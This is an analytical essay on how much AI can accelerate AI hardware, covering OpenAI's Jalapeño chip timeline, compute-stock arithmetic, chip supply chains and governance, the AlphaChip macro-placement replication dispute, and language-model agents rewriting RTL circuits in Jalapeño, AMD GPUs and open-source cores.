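1. Design and verification. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the usual time for designing a custom chip from scratch at 18 to 24 months. OpenAI (2026) reports nine months for Jalapeño, from initial design to tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), who visited OpenAI's labs, count about 16 months because they start in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team.

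2. Tape-out. By Shan and colleagues' count, this came around the end of October 2025.

3. Wafer processing and packaging. In late June 2026 OpenAI was running sample chips in its lab. Making the first chips, packaging them and getting them to work therefore took at most about eight months.

4. Installation. In OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published in late August, the company was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems in 2026 and greater capacity in 2027.

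5. Training. Companies can use an inference chip as soon as it is running. If the chip is for training, they must also wait for a new model, which takes about three months by Forethought's estimate.

6. New factories, where needed. If existing factories can't make the chip, or can't make enough of it, a company has to build another. Forethought expects that to take years.

If OpenAI keeps to its plan, Jalapeño will have taken about 23 months from initial design to first deployment. On the same schedule, a chip that AI began designing in March 2027 would first be deployed in early 2029, about ten months after Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence. Under Lifland's later median of two years, the chip would arrive shortly before superintelligence.

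The delay also depends on what the AI discovers. Forethought points out that factories can often start making a new chip design straight away. Improvements to lithography take longer, because the manufacturer must first build the new machines and chipmakers must then install them. Discoveries in basic materials science can take longer still. A system restricted to physics and materials might therefore work mostly where the delays are longest.

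### How much one year's chips can add

New chips also join a stock of older ones, which a better design doesn't improve. Suppose the world has 100 units of installed compute and factories would normally add another 100 during the year. If every new chip is 10% better, the factories add 110 units instead, and the total is 210 rather than 200, an increase of 5%.

In general,

gain in total compute = g × N / (S + N)

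where g is the improvement in each new chip, S the compute already installed and N the compute that the new chips would have added without the improvement. The chips also arrive gradually. If factories deliver them at an even rate, the average amount of compute available during the year rises from 150 to 155 units, which is only 3.3%.

A 10% improvement in the efficiency of algorithms would apply to every chip. It would be worth 10 units on the first day and 20 by the end of the year, when the effective total would be 220.

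The difference shrinks with time. If factories keep adding 100 old-style units' worth of chips a year and nobody retires the older ones, the hardware gain reaches 6.7% after two years and 7.5% after three. Owners have good reason to keep old chips. The think tank CNAS (2026) reports that renting an H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2023, cost more in May 2026 than several years earlier because demand had grown faster than supply. If the stock grows faster than in this example, new chips make up more of it and the improvement spreads sooner.

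### A few suppliers

Very few companies can turn an advanced design into chips. The most advanced factories print their finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. According to the newsletter *The Geography of Compute*, each machine is about the size of a bus and costs more than $200 million, and ASML builds only about forty a year. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes over 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the calculating. Two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the logic in an AI accelerator. Japan supplies many of the tools and wafers, and about half of the light-sensitive chemicals.

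Rapid progress in chip technology would need cooperation from firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which gives several companies and governments a chance to slow it down. By contrast, Forethought argues that a single company with enough chips and good algorithms could carry out a software explosion alone.

Finished chips are also easier to supervise than algorithms. Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) favour compute as a target for regulation because a government can detect it, measure it and keep it from people. A large cluster needs a building, a power supply and thousands of chips, while an algorithm fits in a file that anyone can copy. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* adds that an H100 costs about $40,000 and that hundreds of ordinary chips make a poor substitute, so rules for AI chips needn't cover phones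 and laptops.

The AI Futures Project relies on this view in *AI 2040: Plan A*, its July 2026 proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that countries could declare to each other. Equipment to verify the declarations would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

The remaining 1% could still be a lot of compute. A passage from the plan, quoted in the discussion under Larsen's *Additional research for Plan A* (2026), estimates that if China began a year before the deal, it could divert 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance of detection.

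Supervision of chips also doesn't extend to their designs. A circuit layout is a file, and a lab could send it abroad as easily as an algorithm. Inspectors would have their best opportunity when someone tries to manufacture the chip. They would also have to measure what each chip can do, because counting chips would miss a 10% improvement.

### Ways to shorten the wait

Some hardware research doesn't require new chips. An engineering AI could improve the programs that manage power and cooling in a data centre, or the firmware, which is the built-in software that controls things like a chip's clock speed and voltage. Operators could install the update on every compatible machine they own. In the stock example, a 10% gain of this kind would add 10 units on the first day, as a better algorithm would.

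OpenAI has shown that new code can make a finished chip much faster. On Jalapeño, AI-written code ran selected parts of a language model 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts. These figures don't apply to the whole model. The selected parts belong to the design of neural networks, so a system without machine learning knowledge might not have been able to write the faster code. Engineers are more familiar with voltage and cooling, but changes to these probably offer smaller gains.

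AI could also speed up chip design. Roach (2026), in *'This is how AI should be used'*, reports that OpenAI cut typical development times in half, which fits the nine months it gives for Jalapeño. It is hard to say how much of this was due to AI. Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom also saves time by reusing circuits from earlier chips. Shan and colleagues count 16 months, which is much closer to normal.

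Even if design time were truly halved, manufacturing would take just as long. Jalapeño's planned schedule has about 14 months between tape-out and first deployment. With an ordinary design time of 18 to 24 months, the whole process would take 32 to 38 months. Halving the design time would cut that to between 23 and 26 months, a saving of roughly 30%. Further savings in design would matter less and less unless manufacturing also got faster.

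Forethought thinks hardware gains might come faster. Companies would start with improvements that need no changes to factories, and more capable AI could then help them find quicker ways to build and equip factories. Forethought cites fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, as proof that brains can be produced very quickly, though it admits that general-purpose chips may be harder to make than fly brains. The example still suggests that today's delays come from current methods rather than a law of physics. Kokotajlo and Lifland attached the same qualification to their argument.

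A long delay also doesn't mean improvements are rare, because companies work on several generations at once. OpenAI was well into designing Jalapeño's successor before it deployed the first version, and had begun to plan a third. If a company starts a new chip every year and each takes two years, it waits two years for the first and then gets one every year.

### Gains that people can see and want

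Supervision can prevent harm only if the people watching are willing to stop what they see. So far, companies have advertised their hardware gains. OpenAI describes better infrastructure as part of a "flywheel", in which more efficient computing leads to better models, more customers and more money for infrastructure. CNAS found that AI companies couldn't get as many chips as they wanted, so they would have a strong reason to use a better chip.

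The incentive could become much stronger. 80,000 Hours imagines a chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of a skilled office worker, bringing in $20 or even $200 an hour. Investment in chip production would then reach trillions of dollars. A government holding back a better chip would have to give up its share of that income, and might worry that a rival wouldn't do the same.

Even Plan A, which aims to slow AI down, deliberately lets compute grow while heavily limiting progress in algorithms. In a reply under Larsen's post, the plan's team explains that they chose this because algorithms, unlike compute, spread to secret projects. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's study of feedback loops, objects that letting compute grow would pile up "dry tinder", because companies could quickly turn all the extra chips to AI research if the agreement collapsed. Larsen acknowledges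 that mainly limiting compute instead would address this problem and be easier to enforce.

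## Does reinforcement learning lay out chips better than older methods?

All three views depend partly on how much AI can improve hardware. Researchers have examined AlphaChip, Google's program for macro placement, more closely than any other example. It decides where to put a chip's macros, which are large blocks such as memories, before other software fits the much smaller logic circuits around them. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in its TPUs, so the program looks like an early case of the chip technology loop. But researchers have argued since 2021 about whether it places macros better than older software or a skilled engineer.

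### How AlphaChip works

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021), in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, a paper in *Nature*, used reinforcement learning to turn placement into a game with one move per macro:

1. The program reads the netlist as a graph, which is a set of points with lines between them. The points are the macros, the chip's outside connections, and clusters of standard cells (the small logic circuits). The lines show which of them need wires between them. Clustering keeps the graph small. In Google's public test design, it turns about 83,000 cells into 799 clusters.

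2. A graph neural network converts the graph into numbers. It updates the description of each component with information from its neighbours, so the description of a memory comes to reflect what the memory connects to.

3. The program divides the chip's surface into a grid and puts down the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell. Every choice limits the later ones.

4. An older method called force-directed placement positions the clusters. It treats wires as springs that pull connected components together, and it pushes overlapping components apart.

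5. The program scores the finished layout, adjusts its neural networks so that choices that led to good scores become more likely, and starts again from an empty grid. Slides from ISPD, a conference on chip layout, estimate that a round takes about a second and that six hours allow roughly 25,000 rounds.

6. Commercial EDA software takes the best macro positions, places the individual cells and draws the wires. Only then can engineers measure timing and power accurately.

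AlphaChip can also be trained on earlier chips before it lays out a new one. Google calls this pre-training. For the *Nature* paper, the researchers pre-trained it for 48 hours on 20 TPU blocks, then gave it up to six hours to lay out each new block. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* lists memory controllers and data buffers among the blocks used for pre-training.

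Practice matters because the program gets no score until it has placed the last macro. If a layout with 133 macros is bad, the score doesn't show which placement was the mistake. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) criticises AlphaChip for low sample efficiency, meaning it needs a great many attempts to learn.

### How the program scores a layout

Drawing every wire takes too long to repeat thousands of times, so AlphaChip uses a quick estimate called the proxy cost. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, give the formula:

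cost = wire length + γ × density + λ × congestion

The reward is the negative of the cost. Density is the average fullness of the fullest 10% of grid cells. Congestion compares the wiring a grid cell needs with the space available for it, averaged over the worst 5% of values. The weights γ and λ set how much density and congestion count toward the cost.

A net is a group of components that need a common connection. The program estimates the length of its wires from the smallest rectangle that encloses them all:

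length = (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

Suppose a chip measures 10 by 10 units and has three blocks, A, B and C, small enough to treat as points. One net joins A and B, another joins B and C, and a third joins all three.

| Layout | A | B | C | Net A–B | Net B–C | Net A–B–C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (9, 9) | (1, 9) | 16 | 8 | 16 | 40 |
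| B and C swapped | (1, 1) | (1, 9) | (9, 9) | 8 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Close together | (4, 4) | (4, 6) | (6, 6) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Swapping B and C cuts the total wire length by 20%. The program calculates the wire-length term by averaging the wire length over the three nets and dividing by the sum of the chip's width and height, which is 20. This gives 0.667, 0.533 and 0.133 for the three layouts.

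The tight layout has by far the shortest wires, but real blocks take up space and the wires between them could run out of room. Suppose its density is 0.9 and its congestion is 1.5, compared with 0.5 and 0.6 for the swapped layout. If both weights are 0.5, the tight layout scores 0.133 + 0.45 + 0.75 = 1.333 and the swapped one scores 0.533 + 0.25 + 0.30 = 1.083. Lower scores are better, so the program learns to favor the swapped layout. If both weights are 0.01, the tight layout scores 0.157 and the swapped one 0.544, so the tight one is better. The weights therefore strongly affect what the program learns. Cheng and colleagues report that the *Nature* paper gives 0.01 for both, that Google's public code uses 1.0 for density and 0.5 for congestion, and that Google engineers advised them to use 0.5 for both.

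None of the three terms measures timing. Shorter wires usually help signals arrive on time, but a chip's speed depends on its slowest path, which may include only a few of the wires.

### Simulated annealing and other rivals

The main rival in this dispute is simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that involves no neural network and no training. It starts with a complete layout and makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros or shifting one. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. It also keeps some that raise the cost, because a layout sometimes has to get worse before it can get better. In the standard version, the chance of keeping a harmful change is

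p = e^(−Δ/T)

where Δ is the increase in cost and T is a number called the temperature, which falls as the search goes on. At a temperature of 0.005, a change that adds 0.005 to the cost has a 37% chance of surviving. Once the temperature has dropped to 0.001, the chance is only 0.7%.

Annealing can use the same proxy cost as AlphaChip, so researchers can compare the two search methods directly. Annealing can also move any macro again at any time, whereas AlphaChip has to start a new layout to correct an early mistake.

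Other programs move many components at once. RePlAce, an academic program, treats them as electric charges that repel one another and so spread out over the chip. A commercial program from the EDA company Cadence places macros and standard cells together.

### Google's results and its use of AlphaChip

*Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the preprint of the *Nature* paper, compares layouts for four TPU blocks. In every block, the slowest signal missed its deadline by less in the layout from Google's method than in the one from human designers. The delays ranged from 11 to 84 picoseconds with Google's method and from 18 to 136 with human designers. In one block, the method also reduced power by 12%, from 3.56 to 3.13 watts.

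Google's method produced shorter wires than the human layouts in two blocks and very slightly longer wires in the other two. The total time by which signals missed their deadlines was also lower than in the human layouts in two blocks and higher in two. RePlAce produced shorter wires than Google's method in two blocks, but its slowest signals arrived later in all four. According to the preprint, human designers could take several weeks to do what the program finished in under six hours.

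Google then used the method in real chips. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium, the next generation, and 7 in Axion, a general-purpose processor for data centres. The Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek extended the method for its own products. According to Google DeepMind, AlphaChip reduced wire length relative to human layouts, and the average reduction grew with each TPU generation.

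Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind test that Google ran in May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the final layouts without knowing who or what had made each one, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4 with three ties, and another 15 to 1 with four ties. This is the best evidence for Google's side, because it compares finished layouts on the chips Google cares about. But outsiders can't repeat the test, because Google hasn't released the TPU blocks and, according to Goldie and colleagues, the commercial licences forbid public comparisons.

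### The first independent test

Kahng, a chip-design researcher at the University of California, San Diego, reviewed the *Nature* paper before publication and wrote an admiring commentary to accompany it, which he later retracted. When Google released code for its method in 2022, it provided some parts only as programs that outsiders could run but not read, so Cheng, Kahng and colleagues had to work out what those parts did.

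The tests covered three open-source processor designs: Ariane with 133 macros, BlackParrot with 220 and MemPool Group with 324. Each design had versions for 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre manufacturing processes, making six cases. Simulated annealing reached a lower proxy cost than Google's method in four cases and produced shorter wires in five. Google's method did better on total missed deadlines in four. Human experts beat Google's method on the two larger designs. Annealing also had the lower proxy cost on all 17 older public test circuits.

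*Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024) combined these results with an unpublished study by a second team at Google, which had also found that annealing did better. Markov concluded that Google's method was slower and worse than human designers, annealing and commercial software. He also criticised the *Nature* paper for giving figures for only five blocks and for leaving 48 hours of pre-training out of its six-hour running time.

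Goldie and colleagues replied that neither study had tested the method properly. They made four main complaints about the San Diego test:

- It involved no pre-training, which they consider the method's main advantage. On Ariane, they say, an untrained version needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in six.
- It used too little computing power, with 26 processes collecting practice layouts instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16.
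- It stopped training before the program had finished learning.
- It used old manufacturing processes. Google's blocks were for processes below 7 nanometres, where wires run short of room sooner, so the scoring weights may need to change.

In answer to the first complaint, the San Diego team said in a Communications of the ACM news report (2023) that nobody outside Google could repeat the pre-training, because Google had released neither the 20 TPU blocks nor the code for that step. Goldie and colleagues disagree about the code, saying that pre-training only means running the program on several designs in turn. In 2024 Google released a pre-trained version of AlphaChip but still not the blocks. Markov objects that outsiders therefore can't check whether a test circuit was also used in pre-training.

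Markov's article also repeats a former Google engineer's allegations of fraud, which Goldie and colleagues reject. In May 2024, Google and the engineer settled a lawsuit over the engineer's dismissal. *Nature* investigated the paper, did not retract it, and in September 2024 published an addendum with more details of the method. Goldie and colleagues point out that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he co-wrote the unpublished Google study without saying so in his article. They add that a Google committee had found that study's conclusions unsupported by its experiments. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which published Markov's article, has attached an expression of concern to it and is investigating its content and disclosures.

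### The 2025 test

The San Diego team then addressed most of the complaints in a new test, reported in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2025). They used Google's pre-trained AlphaChip, increased the number of collecting processes from 26 to 256 and trained it for twice as long as recommended. They added a 7-nanometre version of each design, bringing the total to nine cases. They also strengthened the annealing program, which now ran 80 searches at once and regularly replaced the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight.

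Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in six of the nine cases and AlphaChip in the other three. Annealing also produced shorter wires than the pre-trained AlphaChip in seven. Cadence's program had the shortest wires of all in eight. These are the results for BlackParrot at 7 nanometres, after commercial software had drawn the wires:

| Method | Wire length (metres) | Worst missed deadline (picoseconds) | Sum of missed deadlines (nanoseconds) | Time (hours) |
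|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.88 | 201 | 1,449 | 58.3 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.27 | 120 | 425 | 9.8 |
| RePlAce | 6.72 | 96 | 590 | 0.2 |
| Cadence | 6.10 | 111 | 240 | 0.65 |
| Human expert | 6.52 | 89 | 357 | under 12 |

AlphaChip came last on every measure here, even though it used eight GPUs and hundreds of processor threads. Cheng and colleagues estimate that on the 45-nanometre version of the same design, AlphaChip used the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing and fewer than three for Cadence's program.

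AlphaChip did especially badly on BlackParrot. In six of the nine cases, AlphaChip had a smaller sum of missed deadlines than annealing, but that advantage is hard to interpret because timing varied widely between runs. In nine runs of an untrained AlphaChip on the 7-nanometre Ariane, the sum averaged 160 nanoseconds, with a standard deviation of 88. Ten runs of annealing averaged 94 nanoseconds, with a standard deviation of 33.

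The team also tried Google's 7-nanometre version of Ariane. Their AlphaChip runs reached a proxy cost of 0.761, slightly better than the 0.787 in Google's published example, so they had probably set the program up correctly. Annealing reached 0.750, with an estimated wire length 14% shorter than AlphaChip's.

Goldie and colleagues had also objected that a commercial program released after their paper might have borrowed from it, so Cheng and colleagues tested a 2019 version of Cadence's program. On the 7-nanometre Ariane, its layout still had wires 13% shorter than those of the pre-trained AlphaChip.

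Some of the new results support Google. When the team joined four copies of Ariane into one design with 532 macros, an untrained AlphaChip never learned to place them, while the pre-trained one succeeded. Pre-training therefore matters on large designs, though it saved no time on a single Ariane. The results also weaken an older criticism. In 2023 Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip's wire length was up to 10% shorter when a commercial program supplied rough starting positions for the components. The effect disappeared in the new test, and Goldie and colleagues had also found no effect on a TPU block.

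The test still doesn't settle how good Google's current system is. In *Delving into Macro Placement with Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Songhori and colleagues (2021) replaced the force-directed step with a newer program, DREAMPlace, and Google now recommends this version. Cheng and colleagues left this version out of their main comparison because they wanted to test the claims in the *Nature* paper. Their 7-nanometre versions of BlackParrot and MemPool Group also rely on an academic model of a manufacturing process rather than one a factory uses.

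They knew of no published, successful reproduction of Google's results by an outside group as of November 2025. Thomas Andersen, a vice president at Synopsys, said in 2026 that attempts to use reinforcement learning in the core algorithms of chip design hadn't really worked, though his company has an interest in the older methods. Academic work continues, and *Coarse-to-Fine Macro Placement via Evolutionary Search and Critical Macro Tuning* (2026) lists seven later systems that learn to place macros, including one that improves an existing layout instead of starting from an empty grid. Cheng and colleagues complain that most papers on such systems use old contest circuits and don't report the timing or power of the finished design.

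### Benchmarks, deployment and finished chips

Public benchmarks are the best way to compare methods, because anyone can rerun them and give each program the same task. On this evidence, AlphaChip as published is not better than the older methods, and it takes far more computing power to run. But benchmark designs may differ from the ones a company builds. A program trained on 20 TPU blocks could well do better on the next TPU than on BlackParrot.

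Google's use of AlphaChip shows that its layouts were good enough to manufacture, but not that another method would have done worse. Markov suggests that Google may have used its own tool out of loyalty, on blocks that didn't limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd for a project worth billions of dollars, and say they had to work for a long time to win the TPU team's trust. The rise from 10 layouts to 25 suggests that the engineers were satisfied, but it can't show how much AlphaChip added without data on the alternatives they tried.

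Wire length is a poor guide to the finished chip's performance. In the 45-nanometre BlackParrot, Cadence's layout had 30% less wire than the pre-trained AlphaChip's but used only 3.1% less power. If a whole accelerator saved that much power at the same speed, a data centre with a fixed power supply would get about 3.2% more compute. The proxy cost is an even worse guide. On the 7-nanometre BlackParrot, the human layout had a higher proxy cost than AlphaChip's (1.186 against 0.908) but 27% less wire. Across 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane, Cheng and colleagues found that proxy cost had a rank correlation of 0.40 with wire length and 0.09 with the sum of missed deadlines. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two measures ranked the layouts in the same order.

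Goldie and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this analysis because it included only layouts with a low proxy cost. The objection is fair, since a narrow range tends to hide a correlation. But towards the end of its search the program has to choose among good layouts, and the proxy cost predicts timing poorly among those.

Markov notes that Google hasn't reported how much AlphaChip improved the speed or power of any particular production chip. The gain in design time is also uncertain. The ISPD slides list Google's figure for manual placement as six weeks, with question marks, but the human experts in the San Diego tests needed less than 12 hours for each design. Saving the full six weeks would shorten a normal design period of 18 to 24 months by 6–8%, or by less if engineers do other work during placement.

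### What the placer needs to know

A netlist for an AI accelerator contains nothing about the models that will run on the chip or how developers train them. AlphaChip's score depends only on the layout's geometry. It has laid out parts of TPUs, parts of a general-purpose processor and an open-source processor, and needed no information about what they were for.

Building AlphaChip required machine learning knowledge, but the program has learned only about chip layouts, which makes it a strictly domain-restricted AI. It has helped design chips that Google uses to train its most capable models.

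The replication dispute is therefore about the size of the gain, not whether chip layout requires machine learning knowledge. If Google is right, a system that uses no knowledge of AI models has measurably improved AI hardware. If the critics are right, AlphaChip is weak evidence that AI can speed up hardware research, because annealing and commercial software could have done the work at least as well. None of these methods uses knowledge of AI models, so a ban on machine learning knowledge wouldn't have kept any of them from laying out a TPU.

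Placement is a favourable case for this argument, because architects have already built their knowledge of the workload into the netlist by the time the placer receives it. Placement also limits what AI can add, since the placer can only move components. Agents that rewrite the circuits have more room to improve the design.

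## What language-model agents have added to real AI chips

The agents that rewrite a chip's circuits are language models that use tools to edit files and run programs on them, then choose their next step from the results. Since 2025, companies have used language models on chips built for AI, and some of the rewritten circuits are now in manufactured chips. Engineers can compare each of these circuits with the one it replaced, which makes the gains easier to measure than AlphaChip's. The gains look much smaller when measured across a whole chip.

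### How an agent improves a circuit

Suppose part of a chip has to calculate a × b + a × c. Code that follows this formula directly describes two multipliers and an adder. An agent could rewrite it as a × (b + c), which needs only one multiplier and one adder. A simple multiplier for 16-bit numbers contains about 15 adders, so the new circuit is roughly half the size. Synthesis software can find many easy savings like this without help, so an agent has to look for less obvious ones. A typical cycle has five steps:

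1. The agent reads the RTL code and any reports on the circuit's speed and size, and proposes a change.

2. It edits the code and runs a simulation on sample inputs, which quickly catches crude mistakes.

3. An equivalence checker, a program that compares two circuits, searches for any input that would make the new output differ from the old one. It relies on logical proof because trying every input would take too long. Two 32-bit numbers have 2⁶⁴ possible combinations, and a computer testing a billion a second would need about 585 years.

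4. Synthesis software turns the code into a netlist and estimates its PPA. The estimate is rough, because nobody has placed the components or drawn the wires yet.

5. The agent keeps the change if the proof succeeds and the estimate improves. Otherwise it tries something else.

The proof is especially useful for floating-point circuits, where rounding can break the rules of ordinary algebra. If a circuit keeps only two digits, 1.3 × 1.1 + 1.3 × 1.1 comes to 2.8, but 1.3 × (1.1 + 1.1) comes to 2.9, so the checker would reject the rewrite above. Proofs are harder for circuits that store information, because the checker has to consider every possible state of the circuit as well as every input.

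Researchers have only recently begun to measure how well language models optimize register-transfer level (RTL) code. *A New Benchmark for the Appropriate Evaluation of RTL Code Optimization* (2026) points out that earlier tests mainly checked whether the models' RTL code was valid. It offers 36 handmade circuits, each with an inefficient version for the model to improve, and measures power, performance and area.

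### Jalapeño's arithmetic circuits

OpenAI described its work on real chips in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026). *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Ifeng, gives the main figures. In early 2025, OpenAI began using GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, on the circuits of the Jalapeño chip. OpenAI's models now use Synopsys's electronic design automation tools to check that a change preserves a circuit's function and to estimate the circuit's power, performance and area.

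In Jalapeño's vector unit, which does arithmetic on lists of numbers, the AI changed adders, multipliers and the circuits that convert between number formats. It also rearranged the pipeline, the series of stages that a calculation passes through on successive clock cycles, so that the chip stores fewer intermediate results. In the matrix unit, which does the large multiplications that make up most of a neural network's arithmetic, the AI redesigned floating-point circuits and circuits that add up many low-precision products.

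One rewritten multiplier used about 15% less standard-cell area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A rewritten adder also shrank by about 15%, with no change in speed. OpenAI estimates that the AI's changes together cut standard-cell area by about 13% in the vector unit and 10% in the matrix unit, and it confirmed the improvements when testing the finished silicon. OpenAI's models were much weaker at tape-out than they are now, so current models might save more.

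### What the area cuts mean for a whole chip

The two units share the chip with memory, internal wiring and connections to the outside. OpenAI's published figures don't include each unit's share of the area, and Tom's Hardware could only guess at the layout from photographs. If v is the fraction of the chip covered by the vector unit's standard cells before the changes, and m the same fraction for the matrix unit, then

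fraction of the chip saved = 0.13v + 0.10m

These are the results for three assumed pairs of shares:

| Vector unit's cells | Matrix unit's cells | Chip area saved | Extra chips from the same silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 30% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| 15% | 45% | 6.5% | 6.9% |

In the middle case, a company that made the chip smaller would get about 4.5% more chips from each disc of silicon, ignoring defects and waste at the edges. It could instead keep the chip the same size and add more arithmetic circuits. The cells that filled 40% of the chip now need only 35.7%, so 12% more of them fit in the original space. OpenAI seems to have chosen the second option, since it says AI let the team fit more computing performance into the chip.

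If a chip spends half its time calculating and half waiting for memory, adding 12% more arithmetic circuits lets it do only about 5.7% more work, because the waiting doesn't get any shorter. The extra circuits also use electricity, so an operator with a fixed power supply might gain less than 5.7% unless the redesigned circuits use less energy per operation.

### Jalapeño's advantage over other chips

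Jalapeño's overall lead over its rivals is much larger than this. OpenAI tested it on three openly available language models against systems built on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 accelerators. At peak throughput, it did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt. Even if the AI's circuit changes contributed the full 5.7%, Jalapeño without them would still have done about 1.42 times as much work per watt as the Nvidia systems in the least favourable test.

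OpenAI mainly credits designing the chip, memory, network and software together for language models. It tried to keep data close to the circuits that use it so that the chip would spend less time waiting. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* reports that Jalapeño has 64 sections, each paired with its own slice of memory, which together can move up to 15.4 terabytes a second. The article's figure for Nvidia's 72-accelerator GB300 system works out to 8 terabytes a second per accelerator. Jalapeño's peak arithmetic speed is lower than that of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips. Jon Peddie Research also points to Jalapeño's small, hardware-managed local memories, which cut the fixed delays found in other designs.

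The comparison also depends on how OpenAI counted power. It used each chip's official rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. Jalapeño never used more than 550 watts for long in the tests. A comparison based on each system's measured power use might give a different ratio.

AI may have contributed to the larger advantage in ways that the area figures don't measure. OpenAI used it to explore designs and speed up testing, but hasn't estimated how much this improved the architecture. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design with help from Broadcom. Shan and colleagues accept that AI sped up the work, but also credit heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team. On this evidence, most of Jalapeño's lead could have come from people.

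Jalapeño can add to training compute only indirectly. As Axios notes, OpenAI didn't design it for training new models and still relies heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers. The chip could free some of those suppliers' accelerators for training by taking over the work of answering users.

### AMD's designs and open processors

OpenAI's work with AMD is more directly connected to training, because companies can train models on AMD's GPUs as well as run them. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's models rewrote the RTL code of important blocks in AMD's flagship GPU and improved their power, performance and area (PPA) by up to 14%. AMD's engineers had already optimised these blocks heavily. AMD has included some of the changes in a design it recently taped out, and has added others to its production files for later versions. The improvement was below 10% on a block for AMD's next flagship CPU.

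The 14% is the best of several results, and "PPA" could refer to power, speed, area or some combination. If it means 14% less power, and the improved blocks account for 30% of the GPU's power use, the whole GPU would use 4.2% less power. A site with a fixed power supply could then do about 4.4% more work. This is similar to the estimate for Jalapeño, although both estimates depend on assumed shares.

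The speed of the work may matter more. OpenAI says it made about a year's normal progress on the GPU blocks in under five months, which would be at least 2.4 times the usual pace. If agents kept finding savings at this pace, a company could put more improvements into each generation of chips.

Agents have found much larger gains in processors that large companies haven't spent years refining. *From Seed to BLOOM* (2026) describes MiracleGro, a system in which agents study the performance of BOOM, an open-source processor core, and then redesign it. In less than a month, they made it 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs. The new core does 85% more work per clock cycle, and its clock runs 27% faster. It is also 33% larger, so it is about 1.76 times as fast per unit of area. An accelerator designer can't expect a gain of that size, because BOOM is a general-purpose processor and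 had far more room for improvement than AMD's blocks.

OpenAI also tested its models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two small open-source processor cores, in 9,881 scored runs. GPT-6.2 Astra, using about 112,000 tokens per run, had the highest average score for speeding up each core. On PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as the earlier GPT-6 Astra. All five models did better when they designed a core from a written specification than when they improved an existing one. OpenAI warns that this result may be misleading, because a model starting from scratch could leave out features such as performance counters and some instructions.

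### When a design passes its tests and still fails

OpenAI's best-documented changes are to adders and multipliers, where engineers can state exactly what the circuit should do and often prove that a new version does it. *AIChipBench*, by Wang and colleagues, tests agents on the harder job of writing or adapting the RTL code for a complete accelerator that runs one particular language model, such as a small version of Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama. The accelerator also has to store the results of earlier steps correctly.

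Four agents made 9,136 attempts. In one part of the study, Wang and colleagues varied the feedback an agent received when its design failed a test. The feedback showed only that the output was wrong, also that something in memory was wrong, or exactly which stored number had first gone wrong. Identifying that number raised the share of accepted designs by 25.0 to 46.9 percentage points compared with reporting output errors alone, and it helped in all 12 combinations of agent and task. Agent time per accepted design fell from 13.4 hours to 6.5.

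Agents' success therefore depends partly on the tests people build for them. To give this feedback, the researchers had to write a reference program that calculates the correct contents of memory after every step. A team designing an entirely new kind of chip would need to write a similar program before its agents could benefit from such feedback.

Even good feedback didn't make the designs reliable. Agents submitted 148 designs that passed every test available to them and then failed the hidden ones. The hidden tests also missed a lot, since 45 of the 69 accepted designs later failed. When Wang and colleagues retested a wider set of 144 designs, 85 input sequences exposed an error, and in 17 of those the output was correct and only the memory was wrong.

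In a separate part of the benchmark, agents started with a working accelerator and had to make it at least 5% faster with at most 2% more circuitry. More than a third of these attempts ended without a correct design. The overall score, from 0 to 100, multiplies the success rates on the two parts, so an agent that succeeded half the time on both would score 25. OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored about 25, while OpenAI's Astra 6 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored below 17.

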